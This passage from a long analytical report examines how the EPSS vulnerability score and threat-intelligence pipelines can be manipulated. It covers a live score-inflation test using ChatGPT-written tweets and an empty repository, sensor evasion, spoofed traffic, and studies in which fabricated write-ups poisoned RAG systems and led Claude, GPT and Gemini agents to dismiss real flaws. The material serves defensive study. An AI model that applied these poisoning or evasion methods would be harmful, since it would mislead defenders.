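| Severity, type of weakness and maker | 1,299 | NIST |
| Age | 1 | Nobody |

Attackers can influence KEV, Google's list and the labels only by attacking, because all three record flaws that somebody has already exploited. Only four inputs, about 0.3% of the total, are open to everyone. That small share makes the model look safer than it is, because three-quarters of the inputs are names of software makers, and nearly all of those are "no" for any particular flaw.

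Jacobs and colleagues measured the importance of the inputs with SHAP values, which split each prediction into one contribution per input, with the contributions adding up to the model's output. Published exploit code was the strongest category. The strongest single input was the number of references in the CVE record, followed by the phrases "remote attackers" and "code execution" in the description and by the presence of code in Exploit-DB. Institutions control all four. These results are averages over all flaws, however, and every category had a few cases in which an input contributed far more than usual.

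The developers could not simply drop GitHub, because most new exploit code appears there. In 2022 people published exploits for 1,591 flaws on GitHub, compared with 196 in Exploit-DB and 94 in Metasploit.

The model used tweets much more crudely than the Maryland predictors did. It counted original posts that mentioned a flaw and ignored what they said, so an attacker would not need to imitate the wording of genuine warnings. Jacobs and colleagues wrote that they did not try to check the posts' content or filter out automated ones. All CVEs together typically drew about 1,300 tweets a day. Over 90 days, that is less than one tweet per published flaw, and most tweets are about a few famous flaws, so even a few posts about an old, obscure flaw would stand out.

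Version 4 added mentions from hundreds of websites and news feeds, public reports from the bug bounty company HackerOne, and the list of flaws that the search engine Shodan scans for. Where NIST has not supplied a severity score or product name, version 4 can use the entry from the organization that issued the CVE number. Some control over this data has therefore moved from one government agency to many organizations, including the makers of the flawed software.

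### One old flaw, some tweets and an empty repository

*Exploiting Trusted Systems* (Ikar, 2024) describes an attempt to change a live EPSS score. Ikar is a data scientist at Morphisec, a security company that sells its own product for prioritizing flaws. Ikar targeted CVE-2017-1235 because GitHub held no exploit code for it and hardly anyone had mentioned it on Twitter, which would make any effect easier to see.

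Ikar had ChatGPT write tweets about the flaw and created a GitHub repository whose name described it as an exploit but which contained only one empty file. Afterward, the flaw's published score rose from 0.1 to 0.14, and its percentile, the share of flaws with the same or a lower score, rose from 41 to 51.

Unlike the Maryland simulations, this test was run on a system in daily use, and anyone who downloaded that day's file got the altered score. Ikar ran it to demonstrate a weakness, and nobody has reported that the score misled a defender.

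The scores are almost certainly percentages. EPSS gives a probability between 0 and 1, so a score of 0.1 would normally mean a 10% chance of attack. But in October 2023, with the same version of the model, only 2.7% of the flaws that FIRST examined scored 0.1 or more, which would put such a flaw around the 97th percentile, not the 41st. Many websites show EPSS scores as percentages, and a 0.1% chance does fit a position slightly below the middle. FIRST's archive of daily scores would confirm whether this is right. If it is, the estimated chance of attack rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1.4 in 1,000.

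An increase of 0.04 percentage points in the score moved the flaw up ten percentile points because scores in the lower half of the ranking are so close together. Empirical Security counted about 239,000 flaws with a CVSS score when it released version 4, so a rise of ten percentile points means overtaking roughly 24,000 flaws.

### What the experiment can show

Ikar acknowledged that something else might have changed the score. The main argument against a coincidence is that the flaw's score had changed only once before, more than a year earlier. That is reasonable evidence, because if a score changes by itself about once a year, the chance that it does so in any given week is about 2%.

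But one flaw's score history cannot rule out a cause that affected many flaws at once, such as a correction to a data source or an adjustment to the model. A control group could have done so at no cost, since FIRST publishes every flaw's score each day. If the scores of similar flaws that Ikar left alone had not changed, the case that the false evidence moved the score would be much stronger. Ikar did not report such a comparison or repeat the test on other flaws.

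Even without an attacker, scores can change much more than Ikar reported. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213* shows one flaw's score moving between 0.04% and 0.05% in the spring of 2026, then jumping to 0.71% on June 15, the day version 5 came out. The new model is the likely cause. The Morphisec test took place about three months before the switch from version 3 to version 4, so a change of version does not explain its result.

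Ikar also used the tweets and the repository together, so the test cannot show which one mattered. The model may no longer have been receiving data from Twitter. The 2023 paper lists tweets among the inputs of version 3, but Empirical Security later reported that version 4 had dropped "a handful of sources that stopped updating" and did not name them. If Twitter was one of them, the feed may have failed before December 2024, and the tweets may have had no effect. Either way, the repository is the more likely cause because it changed a yes-or-no input from "no" to "yes". If so, the system that collected exploit code had accepted an empty file as an exploit.

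Other evidence also suggests a small effect. Nucleus Security's *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late*, a vendor's study of flaws in the KEV catalog, found that public attack code alone rarely moved a score much. Large increases came when media coverage and work on exploits arrived together.

The experiment only raised the score, so it is evidence of inflation but not direct evidence that an attacker could hide a flaw. The increase was also far too small to crowd out other flaws. Suppose a team's flaws are spread across the ranking like flaws in general, and the team can fix the top 15%. A flaw would wait at the 51st percentile just as it would at the 41st, and the flaws at the top would be unaffected. Mertens's alert script would rate the urgency "low" in both cases. To take up the team's time, a decoy would have to reach the top few percent, where estimated probabilities are dozens of times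 higher than 0.14%.

Ikar did not try to find out how far a score could move, and tested only one flaw, which had few other signs of danger. Because boosted trees combine inputs, the same false evidence might change the scores of some flaws more and others not at all, so this one test does not establish the range of possible effects.

### The developers' answer

In 2019 Jacobs and colleagues mentioned only one way attackers might respond to EPSS, by picking flaws it rated as unlikely targets. By 2023 the developers had also considered that malicious actors might poison or otherwise alter its input data, such as data from GitHub and Twitter. They left the problem to future work because they had no evidence of such attacks and because the use of many separate sources "would reduce the leverage of adversaries".

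The argument about separate sources has experimental support. The StingRay attack on the 2018 Maryland predictor usually failed, mainly because the attacker could not manipulate some of the predictor's inputs. The Morphisec result is also consistent with the argument, since false evidence in two places barely changed the estimated probability.

The protection is weaker if the sources copy one another. A false claim about an exploit might start on GitHub, spread on social media and then appear on news sites, so the model would receive it as several pieces of evidence. Version 4's feed of web mentions makes this more likely than it was in 2023, although it also means the claim has to convince more people before it has much effect on the score. No one has published a test of either effect on EPSS.

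The absence of known attacks is less reassuring, because Jacobs and colleagues did not describe any search for manipulation and counted tweets without checking them. Ikar's change became known only because Ikar wrote about it, and a change that small would be easy to overlook among more than 200,000 scores.

False evidence could also suppress the scores of real threats by poisoning the training data. If enough empty or fake repositories accumulated for flaws that nobody attacked, the next version might give less weight to code on GitHub, and real threats whose main warning sign was a GitHub exploit would score lower. Nobody has published a test of this on EPSS. The effect would be slow to appear, since two years passed between versions 3 and 4.

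### A model that outsiders cannot inspect

A year before the 2023 paper, CERT/CC, a security center at Carnegie Mellon University, published a critique that raised a different objection (CERT/CC, 2022). Its author was a member of the EPSS working group at FIRST. Anyone can join the group, but the author wrote that it was open only in the sense that people could attend meetings and ask questions. According to the critique, a handful of members had the code and data, and the others relied on the performance figures that those members released. The working group had no formal oversight of how those members developed the model.

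The critique concerned version 2, whose records of attacks came from the customers of two companies, Fortinet and AlienVault. It estimated that only about 10% of CVEs had a detection signature, so the sensors could not have recorded attacks on the rest. It also noted that the model gave low scores to flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting in internet-connected devices, and advised organizations to check whether EPSS worked for their own systems before depending on it.

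Part of this is now out of date, because Cyentia, the research firm that ran the service before Empirical Security, has listed seven suppliers of attack data, including Cisco and the Shadowserver Foundation. Access has changed less, and FIRST states that it does not share the data, the model or the code, partly because commercial suppliers asked it not to.

The secrecy both helps and hinders manipulation. Outsiders cannot find out which evidence raised a particular score, so a defender who suspects a false signal has to guess at the cause. Users of the score also had no public way to tell whether Twitter, one of its listed sources, was still working as a source. But an attacker cannot practice on an exact copy of the system, and lacking one sharply reduced success in the Maryland tests on Android malware. FIRST does publish new scores every day, though, so an attacker can see whether an attempt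 worked.

### Better recognition of exploit code

The version 5 change most relevant to the Morphisec test is to the classifier that finds and sorts published exploit code before the main model uses it. Empirical Security reported that this classifier had become better at identifying repositories that may indicate a higher risk of attack. If it examines a repository's contents, an empty file with a suggestive name should count for less than it apparently did in 2024.

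The company has not published the classifier's error rates or said whether it tested the classifier on deliberate fakes. A classifier can get better at sorting the repositories people normally publish and still be easy to fool with code written to look like an exploit. The 23% gain for the whole model does not show whether the classifier resists such fakes, because it measures how well version 5 ranks flaws in general, and StingRay hid single flaws without lowering that kind of measure.

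FIRST's answers to common questions do not discuss manipulation, and neither do Empirical Security's announcements of versions 4 and 5. To explain why people should trust the scores, FIRST cites standard statistical methods and tests against later attacks. Empirical Security describes safeguards in more detail for its commercial model. Staff monitor whether data arrives on time and in the expected amounts, whether the inputs have changed in unusual ways, and whether many scores have shifted at once. These checks are meant to catch broken feeds. They might also catch a large campaign of fake posts, but a few false items about one flaw would probably go unnoticed.

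Ikar advised defenders to watch for large changes in a score and investigate the reasons. Some already treat changes as a signal. *Not just the score*, from the security company runZero, quotes its employee Tod Beardsley as finding the changes "more interesting" than the scores themselves. Watching for changes could give early warning of real attacks, but it also gives attackers another reason to inflate scores. A team that investigates sudden jumps can lose time to a decoy that never ranks near the top.

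### Comparing EPSS with other scores

Koscinski and colleagues applied CVSS, EPSS and two other systems to their 600 Microsoft flaws. One, SSVC, is a decision tree that CISA uses to sort flaws by urgency. The other, the Exploitability Index, combines a neural network's analysis of a flaw's description with the product's history of attacks. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four systems, so a manipulated EPSS score would not stand out just because it differed from the others.

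The researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two systems always match and 0 when they match no more often than chance would produce. It was between −0.01 and 0.03 for every pair of different systems. Some of that disagreement comes from dividing each scale into equal bands. Nearly all EPSS scores are below 10%, so most flaws landed in the lowest EPSS band and a much higher CVSS band. When only the order of the flaws was compared, CVSS and EPSS had a weak to moderate relationship. Some disagreement is also expected because CVSS measures severity and EPSS measures the likelihood of exploitation.

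Ties make the comparison harder still. So many flaws had the same CVSS score that its "top 20" contained 198 of them. By contrast, only four of the 600 flaws fell in the three highest occupied EPSS bands.

Thirteen of the 600 flaws were in the KEV catalog. CVSS rated 12 of them 7 or higher. EPSS scored nine of the 13 below 10% and one above 70%, and had not yet scored the other three. The researchers also checked the EPSS history of all 1,226 flaws in KEV, using the score on the first day of each month before CISA listed the flaw. Before being listed, only 19.9% had ever reached 50%, and 22.4% had no score.

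These numbers make EPSS look worse than it is in some respects. A monthly check can miss a rise in the last days before a listing. A 50% threshold is also very strict, since a score of 10% already puts a flaw near the top of the ranking. In FIRST's test from October 2023, flaws that scored 10% or more made up 63% of those attacked in the following month, though many of these had probably been under attack for a long time and were easier to predict. KEV also includes flaws that attackers used against only a few victims, while EPSS predicts whether a large network of sensors will detect an attempt. In December 2022 those sensors recorded attacks on almost 8,000 flaws, and the KEV catalog covered only 5.9% of them.

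Many flaws that attackers exploit therefore have low EPSS scores without any tampering. An attacker with an exploit for such a flaw has little need to manipulate the model. Severe flaws with low EPSS scores are also common, so a defender who sees one has little reason to find it suspicious.

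## What exploitation sensors miss and what can be faked to them

EPSS gave many flaws low scores before CISA listed them as exploited, partly because the model's developers learn about attacks from sensors, which record some kinds of attack far better than others. When the sensors miss an attack, the flaw stays labeled "not exploited" without the attacker forging anything. People can also send sensors false traffic, for example to make an innocent party look like an attacker.

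### From an attack to a label

Most of the records come from two kinds of sensor. An intrusion detection system monitors traffic to a real network or machine and compares it with signatures, which are patterns typical of particular attacks. When a web request matches the signature for a flaw, the system logs an attempt to exploit it under its CVE identifier. A honeypot is a decoy that imitates a vulnerable machine. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so almost all the traffic it receives is scanning or attacks, and its operators can watch what an intruder does after breaking in.

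Version 3 of EPSS used attack records from Fortinet, AlienVault, GreyNoise and the Shadowserver Foundation. Fortinet alone manages tens of thousands of detection devices, and Jacobs and colleagues put the combined total in the hundreds of thousands. For each flaw and each day, the developers reduce the records to a single yes or no. One attempt seen by one sensor produces the same "yes" as a million attempts worldwide, even if the targeted machine did not have the flaw. The records produced 6.4 million "yes" entries between July 2016 and December 2022.

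### Attacks that leave no record

Jacobs and colleagues list several blind spots besides flaws that have no signature. Most sensors watch traffic from the internet at the edge of a network, so they are much less likely to catch an attack that starts on a machine the intruder already controls or requires the attacker to be nearby. They are also poorly placed to detect attacks on industrial control systems, medical devices and cars. For example, the developers did not expect their data to contain any evidence of attacks on CVE-2022-37418, a flaw in the remote keyless entry of certain car models.

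These gaps do more harm than the same number of errors spread at random. Suppose attackers exploit 10% of the flaws in web servers and 10% of those in hospital equipment. If sensors detect attacks on four out of five exploited web server flaws but only one in 20 exploited hospital flaws, the training data will show exploitation rates of 8% and 0.5%. The model will learn that flaws in hospital equipment are 16 times less likely to be exploited, and it will underestimate the risk of new flaws in the same manufacturers' products.

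Missing records are therefore a bigger problem than faked features. In the 2018 StingRay test, an attacker who knew everything about the exploit predictor but could not change any labels hid only 6% of the targets. An attacker who avoids the sensors affects a label without needing to know anything about the model. Developers who search the training data for forged entries will find nothing, because the only error is a missing record.

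To stay undetected, the attacker has to use the flaw sparingly, because attacks on thousands of organizations will almost certainly reach a sensor. Jacobs and colleagues consider their data plausibly representative of mass exploitation but do not claim the same for targeted attacks. The blind spots are therefore most useful to spies and others who choose their victims individually. Tod Beardsley, the former head of CISA's KEV section, writes in *KEVology*, his analysis of the KEV catalog, that ransomware gangs are rarely as stealthy.

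### Exploited flaws with low scores

CVE-2025-21590, a flaw in Juniper Networks router software, shows how a quiet attack can leave a score with little sensor data to draw on. NVD's *CVE-2025-21590* (2025), the US government's record of the flaw, shows that Juniper submitted it on March 12, 2025, and that CISA added it to KEV the next day. An attacker needs high privileges and access to the shell of the router's operating system, and cannot use the flaw from the router's ordinary command line. The attacker must therefore have already broken in, and using the flaw gives network sensors little to detect.

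The Record's *China continues cyberattacks on routers, this time targeting Juniper Networks devices* reported that the security company Mandiant had traced the campaign against Juniper routers to a Chinese espionage group. The group focused mainly on defense, technology and telecommunications organizations in the United States and Asia.

CVELogic's *CVE-2025-21590* (2025), an entry in a commercial database, lists the Juniper flaw's EPSS score as 1.70% on June 1, 2026, more than a year after the KEV listing. The score was still about 1.7% in September, according to a comparison of several well-known flaws in the blog post *Day 9｜EPSS* (蔡小靚, 2026). A score of 3.6% in that comparison was higher than those of 89% of all CVEs, so a team that fixed only the top tenth of the ranking would have skipped the Juniper flaw.

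In *ГАДАНИЕ НА ВЗЛОМАХ. ПРЕДСКАЗАТЕЛЬНАЯ СИЛА EPSS* (roughly, "Fortune-Telling by Break-Ins: The Predictive Power of EPSS"), Sergey Gordeychik, who runs the Russian security company CyberOK, measured how common such mismatches are. Gordeychik took all 245 flaws that CISA added to KEV in 2025 and looked up each one's EPSS score on the day it was listed. For 42 of them (17%), no score was available. The table shows how many of the 245 a team would have caught by fixing everything above a given score and, for comparison, how many of the 37,907 CVEs numbered for 2025 were above that score on December 29.

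| Lowest EPSS score the team fixes | KEV additions caught | Share of the 245 | 2025 CVEs to fix | Share of the 37,907 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 132 | 53.9% | 8,663 | 22.9% |
| 1% | 78 | 31.8% | 1,078 | 2.8% |
| 10% | 55 | 22.4% | 360 | 0.9% |

A score cutoff that selects about 3% of the year's flaws catches nearly a third of the KEV additions, which is much better than chance but still misses most of them. Gordeychik writes that a 10% cutoff misses half of KEV, but by the counts it misses 78%. SCADA StrangeLove's *EPSS, KEV, and the Joy of Predicting the Past* (2025), an English summary of the analysis, attributes the misses partly to targeted and low-noise attacks.

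Some of these scores were low because the evidence arrived late. CVE-2025-0108 scored 0.043% when CISA listed it and later reached 94%, and CVE-2025-30066 went from 0.036% to 88%. The listing itself can cause part of such a rise, because KEV is one of the model's inputs. Nucleus Security studied 22 flaws listed between October 2025 and March 2026 and found that their EPSS scores moved 121 times as much after the listing as before it. Gordeychik's most striking example, the MongoDB flaw known as MongoBleed, scored 0.041% on the day of its listing. Gordeychik's data ends that day, so it cannot show whether the score later rose.

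Late evidence cannot explain scores that remain low for years. On January 14, 2026, Beardsley found that 24% of the 1,488 flaws then in KEV scored below 10%. The ten lowest-scoring flaws, all in Apple products and published between 2021 and 2025, scored below 0.1%. Beardsley points out that attacks on iPhones tend to be highly targeted, often at journalists and civil rights activists. Sensors on company networks would rarely detect them. But most iPhones have received the updates by now, so the attacks may have stopped, in which case a low forecast for the next 30 days is correct. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether attacks have ended or are going undetected.

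An older study found the problem mostly in new flaws. Parla (2024), in *Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV*, examined 90 flaws with a CVSS score of at least 9 that CISA listed between March 2023 and July 2024. Of the 57 published in 2023 or later, 42 had consistently low EPSS scores before the listing. All but two of the older flaws already scored high. The results are for version 3 of EPSS, but they fit the explanation that sensors and their signatures take time to catch up with a new flaw.

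A low EPSS score also doesn't mean that a flaw is hard to exploit. In *FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026), AI agents built small test applications containing known flaws and then attacked them. The agents triggered or exploited 68% of the 603 flaws, including 69% of those with an EPSS score below 0.1% and 63% of those at 10% or more. These rates suggest that attackers who want to stay unnoticed have many usable flaws to choose from, but they don't show how often real attacks would succeed, because the test applications lacked the defenses of real systems.

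### Keeping away from the sensors

Attackers can also avoid sensors whose locations they know. Kempen, Mok and colleagues (2026) compared what three network telescopes recorded in April 2025 in *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation*. A network telescope is a set of otherwise unused internet addresses that records everything sent to it and never replies. The largest, at the University of California San Diego, has more than 10 million addresses and has long been well known to researchers. A Dutch research network runs the second, which has about 65,000 addresses in a location that is not public. The researchers built the third from 336 small machines rented from five cloud companies.

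Together the telescopes detected about 941,000 scanners, meaning sources that probe many addresses or many ports on the same machine. Of these, 92% appeared in one telescope and 0.6% appeared in all three. The Dutch telescope alone detected 96,600 that the others missed, although it is more than 150 times smaller than the one in San Diego.

Those figures are consistent with scanners avoiding the well-known addresses, but they do not prove it. Some scanners target particular regions or types of network, and the cloud telescope was so small that it would miss many scanners by chance. The researchers estimate that a scanner sending 100,000 packets a second to random addresses would hit the San Diego telescope about 226,000 times in 15 minutes and the cloud machines seven times. They lowered the detection threshold for smaller telescopes to compensate, which can reduce the problem but not remove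 it.

The traffic a sensor records also depends on what leads scanners to it. *A Detailed Measurement View on IPv6 Scanners* (2025) tested this on IPv6, the newer internet address system, which is too large to scan completely. Scanners reacted to signals such as a newly announced network or an entry in the internet's directory of names, and different signals attracted different scanners. Earlier work by Izhikevich and others, which Kempen and colleagues cite, found that scanners avoid networks without live services.

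An intruder can examine a honeypot that offers a live service and may recognize it as a decoy. *HoneyGPT* (2024) compared Cowrie, a honeypot that imitates a command line with fixed responses, with one that used a language model to respond. Intruders who checked the system they had entered could recognize Cowrie by its rigid answers, and they often left early. Others gave up when Cowrie could not run their more complex commands. The language-model honeypot kept intruders engaged for longer and recorded techniques that Cowrie had not. It is difficult to tell from a log whether an intruder recognized the decoy or just found it useless, but either way the record ends before the later stages of the attack.

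An attacker who leaves a decoy early may still cause the flaw to be labeled as exploited in the EPSS data, because a single attempt with a known signature is enough. The flaw stays unlabeled only if the attacker recognizes the decoy before trying the exploit. The studies of scanners and honeypots did not measure how often that happens, or how many CVEs lack an "exploited" label because of it.

### Traffic with a forged sender

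Every internet packet carries a source address that the sender fills in. On networks that do not check outgoing traffic, the sender can enter somebody else's address, which is called spoofing. Any reply goes to the owner of that address. An organization that identifies attackers by source address alone will blame the wrong party.

In late October 2024, someone sent connection requests to many networks with the addresses of Tor relays forged as the source. Tor hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through these relays, most of them run by volunteers. The networks that received the requests complained, and relay operators began to get abuse complaints from their hosting companies accusing their machines of scanning other networks. The Tor Project reported on November 8 that the source of the forged packets had been found and shut down the day before. A few relays had gone offline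 temporarily, and Tor's users were not affected.

GreyNoise, which supplies attack records for EPSS, has described much larger bursts of spoofed traffic. It reported in September 2024 that it had been tracking these "noise storms" since January 2020 and that they involved millions of forged addresses. The company did not establish who sent them or why, but suggested explanations ranging from hidden communication to misconfigured equipment.

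Both cases involved real traffic on the live internet. In the Tor case, the forged packets made innocent machines look hostile, which is a form of inflation, and took up their operators' time. The noise storms left analysts with a lot of misleading data to explain. Similar forgeries could put innocent addresses on blocklists, which security teams use to block traffic or raise the urgency of alerts. However, no published account shows that either episode changed a software flaw's ranking or made a real alert rank lower.

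Forged addresses have little effect on the labels for most flaws. To attack a web server, for example, a client must first set up a connection, which requires receiving the server's reply. A sender using someone else's address never gets that reply, so it cannot send the request that contains the exploit. Forged connection requests can therefore mislead defenders about who is scanning, but they do not match the signature of a particular web flaw.

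False records of exploitation can also come from real addresses. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish exploitation attempts by researchers or companies from malicious ones. They believe harmless attempts are a small share of the total but cannot reliably measure that share. Legitimate scanning is common. Kempen and colleagues identified about 5.9 million connection attempts from well-known services such as Shodan and Censys, which map the internet openly. Most scanning only checks which services are running and would not count as exploitation, but a test that sends a recognizable exploit would.

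A false report of exploitation would make the flaw look exploited in the next training set and tend to raise the scores of similar flaws. It would not raise the daily score directly, because EPSS leaves recent attack records out of that calculation. Even real attack traffic can matter little from day to day, as happened with the Log4Shell flaw. According to Parla, its score under EPSS version 2 fell by more than 30 points when a module for exploiting it disappeared from Metasploit, and recovered when the module returned about 25 days later. Fortinet's sensors recorded heavy attack traffic while the score was low.

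Commercial products that use recent attack records are more exposed to false activity, but nobody has published a test of how far it could move their rankings.

### More sensors, confirmed connections and reports from victims

Defenders can make sensors harder to avoid by pooling data from many places. *Holoscope* (2025) describes a platform on which different organizations each contribute a sensor and share what it records. Results from Kempen and colleagues suggest that spreading sensors across cloud companies would add more than spreading them across one company's regions, although the difference is modest. Of all the sources seen by either of two sensor groups, both groups saw an average of 35% when they were at the same company, compared with 29% when they were in the same region at different companies.

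EPSS pools data from several suppliers and counts an attempt if any one of them reports it, so each additional supplier reduces the number of missed attacks but adds another place where a false record can enter. Requiring two suppliers to agree would make faking harder, but it would also discard many real attacks that only one of them saw, and those are the targeted attacks that the data already lacks.

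Checking connections is an easier protection. A sensor that replies and waits for an answer can confirm that the sender controls the source address, so analysts can leave unconfirmed addresses off blocklists. Passive telescopes cannot do this because they never reply. The check does not establish intent, since an attacker can send false exploit attempts from a rented or hijacked machine with a real address.

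Victims and the specialists who investigate break-ins can report attacks that no internet sensor saw. Mandiant's investigators found the campaign against Juniper routers this way. According to Beardsley, most KEV additions draw on information from security vendors, incident responders, infrastructure operators and government bodies. CISA requires evidence of actual exploitation, so published attack code is not enough. To place a false entry in KEV, someone would have to convince CISA's analysts, which is much harder than sending traffic to a honeypot.

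KEV also misses some exploited flaws because a listing requires a CVE number, a workable fix or other remedy, and some relevance to the US government. Beardsley's example is CVE-2022-21894, known as BlackLotus, which was not in the catalog in January 2026 because it had no straightforward remedy. VulnCheck keeps its own list with fewer restrictions. *UPS Meets Patch Queues* (Gordeychik, 2026) reports 888 additions to that list in 2025 and 245 to KEV, with 196 flaws added to both. For 55% of VulnCheck's additions, the public evidence Gordeychik collected contained no warning sign before the listing.

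*Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, notes that EPSS has known inaccurate values. It proposes a metric that combines a flaw's past EPSS scores to estimate the probability that attackers have already exploited it. A flaw that scored 1.7% in each of 12 successive 30-day periods would have about a 19% chance of having been exploited at some point in that time. The metric helps identify flaws missing from KEV, but it depends on the same sensors as EPSS. If those sensors do not detect a type of attack, combining a year of low scores will still underestimate the chance of exploitation.

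Gordeychik's 2026 paper proposes another approach, ranking flaws by evidence that somebody can check and date, such as vendor advisories, exploit code and confirmed attacks. Two of its rules would also limit manipulation. First, public attention alone can raise a flaw only to a middle level of urgency, and going higher takes stronger evidence. Second, only the organization can lower a flaw's level, so a later lack of sensor activity cannot push it down. In a simulation, teams that could fix 10 to 40 flaws a week had fixed 35–53% of the flaws added to KEV in 2025 by the day they were listed. The teams had to fix between 2.4 and 7.6 flaws for every one that was in KEV. The simulation did not include false evidence, and the second rule would also preserve the effect of false evidence until somebody removed it.

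## Fabricated threat reports given to automated intelligence systems

To fake an attack for a sensor, an attacker has to send traffic that matches a signature, but faking a threat report only takes writing, which language models have made easier. Attackers can also use a report to claim explicitly that a real threat is harmless, which they cannot do with sensor traffic. The damage from such a claim depends on how defenders' software collects and uses reports.

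### How software reads threat reports

Most threat reports are written in prose, typically describing who carried out an attack, which flaws they used, and which files or network addresses other defenders should look for. Extracting these details by hand is slow and inconsistent, according to *From Narrative to Knowledge Graph*, the security company SentinelOne's account of automating the work. Simple pattern matching works well for items with a fixed format, such as network addresses, but it misses most of the information about how those items are connected.

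Older research systems store these connections in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relationships between them. An entry might record that a certain campaign uses a certain tool. One model marks the names of campaigns, tools, flaws and techniques in a report, and another identifies which of them are related and how. Analysts can query the graph, and other software can use it to raise alerts. Unless something checks a false report first, the models extract its claims in the same way as true ones and add them to the graph.

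Newer systems often keep the documents and use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software converts each passage and the analyst's question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then selects the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A language model writes an answer from those passages. In some systems the model works as an agent, which searches repeatedly and acts on what it finds. A false report affects an answer only if the software retrieves it and the model relies on it, and both can be easy to achieve. In PoisonedRAG, an experiment with general-knowledge questions, five false passages per question produced the attacker's chosen answer more than 90% of the time, according to *TRIS* (2026), a paper on defending such systems.

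A query to a knowledge graph may return a false entry alongside the true ones, but a RAG system passes only a few passages to the model, so false passages can take the place of true ones.

### Fake reports from GPT-2 in 2021

Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, generated fake threat intelligence with the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Because the model is so dated, the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. They trained it further on 1,000 articles from the news site Krebs on Security, 16,000 CVE records and 500 technical reports on hacking groups. To produce a fake, they gave the model the first sentence of a real text and let it write the rest. One fake placed APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored group, in Moscow.

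Ten security professionals and threat hunters, with an average of 15 years' experience, then judged 28 real and 28 fake texts each. They accepted 220 of the 280 fakes (79%) and 206 of the 280 real texts (74%). Overall they were right 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The paper gives an accuracy of 36.8%, which does not match these counts. The participants could not look anything up, so the test shows that the fakes read like real reports, but not that analysts would have believed them at work, where a quick search would have corrected the claim about APT41. The fakes they caught contained more language errors, which better models now make less often.

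The researchers also gave a fake report about the SolarWinds hack to a system that builds knowledge graphs. In that hack, discovered in 2020, intruders hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software. The system added two false techniques to the SolarWinds entry. A query for the techniques used in the hack then returned two true ones and two false ones. A query for campaigns that had used one of the false techniques wrongly returned SolarWinds.

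This is general confusion. An analyst might look for the wrong signs of an attack, but the true entries were still there and the fakes did not make the hack look less serious. Ranade and colleagues suggested that more carefully designed fakes could suppress a threat by making a system treat an attacker's chosen addresses as benign, but they left that to future work. They kept all the fakes on their own computers.

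### Tests on newer models

Language models make mistakes with threat reports even when nobody is trying to mislead them. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) attributes many of these errors to background information in real reports. A report about one attack often mentions other groups and earlier attacks, and the model mixes them up. In *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)*, Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2025) asked three open models about 500 serious flaws and, in one test, gave them the description of a different flaw. The models often based their answers on the wrong description. Because models would make some mistakes anyway, an experiment with fake reports needs a comparison without them.

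In *RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework*, Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta (2025) compared ChatGPT-5 Thinking's answers before and after they altered the attack descriptions it was given. In their system, a classifier identifies the type of attack on a network of connected devices. The system then retrieves a description of that type from its knowledge base, and ChatGPT explains the attack and recommends countermeasures. The researchers replaced words in the descriptions with near-synonyms until a smaller model mistook one type of attack for another. The average grade they gave ChatGPT's answers fell from 9.73 to 8.69 out of 10 on one set of network data and from 9.67 to 8.43 on another.

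The answers became vaguer, but none described an attack as harmless, so the confusion was mild. The prompt still named the correct type of attack, which probably limited the damage. The attacker also had to overwrite entries in the defender's own knowledge base, which takes much more access than publishing a fake report.

Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, found a much stronger effect with an attacker who can only publish write-ups. They built an agent that investigates software flaws using 8,651 security write-ups, and added one false write-up about the flaw it was investigating. Each fake took them 30 to 60 minutes to write. They checked whether the agent's plan depended on a claim that appeared only in the fake.

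They tested 11 real flaws, all with CVSS scores of 8.8 or higher, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each fake described a safeguard that would supposedly hinder an attack. The agent rejected the fakes about three well-documented flaws, including Log4Shell. The other eight flaws were too recent to appear in the model's training data, and the agent accepted the fakes about all of them except one in the database software Redis. An earlier Claude model had accepted the Redis fake, but Opus 4.6 had enough information about the relevant part of the software to reject it.

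Park and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the agent can check. It can test some claims against code it can see and others against what the model learned in training. A third kind of claim concerns how outside software behaves when it runs, which the agent could not see and did not try to test. In a separate set of hacking puzzles, agents rejected nearly all fakes of the first kind and accepted nearly all of the third. The newer Claude model rejected more fakes of the second kind than the older one did.

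For the real flaws, however, the researchers assigned these categories partly according to whether the agent had accepted the fake, so the perfect match between category and result does not independently support the explanation. The contrast between well-known and recent flaws is better evidence, and so is the change in the Redis case.

In the puzzles, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro accepted all nine fakes they received, and Claude accepted all five it received. Four of the nine fakes led the agents to dismiss a real flaw (suppression), and the other five sent them after the wrong target or gave them a faulty method (confusion). But the agents were trying to exploit flaws and did not rank them. If a defender used such an agent to judge whether a flaw is dangerous, a false "not exploitable" would probably lower the flaw's rank, but the experiment did not measure that. A fake write-up also leaves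 the other evidence unchanged. One of the seven recent flaws, in Microsoft's SharePoint, had been in the KEV catalog since July 2025, so a team that checked KEV would still have had a strong reason to fix it.

The results describe a bad case for the defender, because the researchers removed correct write-ups where necessary so that the fake had no competition. All three companies' models accepted one fake when the researchers gave it to them directly, but it failed in a full run because the agent found code that contradicted it. Still, correct write-ups are scarce in practice during the first hours after a flaw becomes public, which is also when many attackers act. Newer models' training data will cover the flaws of 2025 but not next month's flaws, just as Opus 4.6's training data did not cover the flaws tested here.

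Park and colleagues also tried two defenses. The first instructed the agent to separate claims it could verify from claims it could not. On five puzzles where agents had always accepted the fake, this reduced acceptance to about zero, because the agents could fall back on the puzzle's source code. The second retrieved several documents and compared them, which worked only when a correct one existed. When a defender has neither source code nor a second account, the agent can at most report that it does not know. The researchers recommend sending such cases to a person, though that uses some of the staff time the agent was meant to save.

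### Burying real reports under fake ones

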